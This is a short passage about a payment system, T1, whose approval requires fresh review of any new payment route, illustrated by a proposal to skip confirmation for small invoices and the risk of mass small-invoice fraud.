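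Under the approval, any new payment route reopens the review, including any way to pay without confirmation. A few months later, a product manager proposes skipping the confirmation screen for invoices under $50, a change users would welcome. T1 goes back to the testers, because the reviewers approved payments on the understanding that a person would see every one. Each possible loss is small, but an attacker could send small invoices to all 200,000 users.
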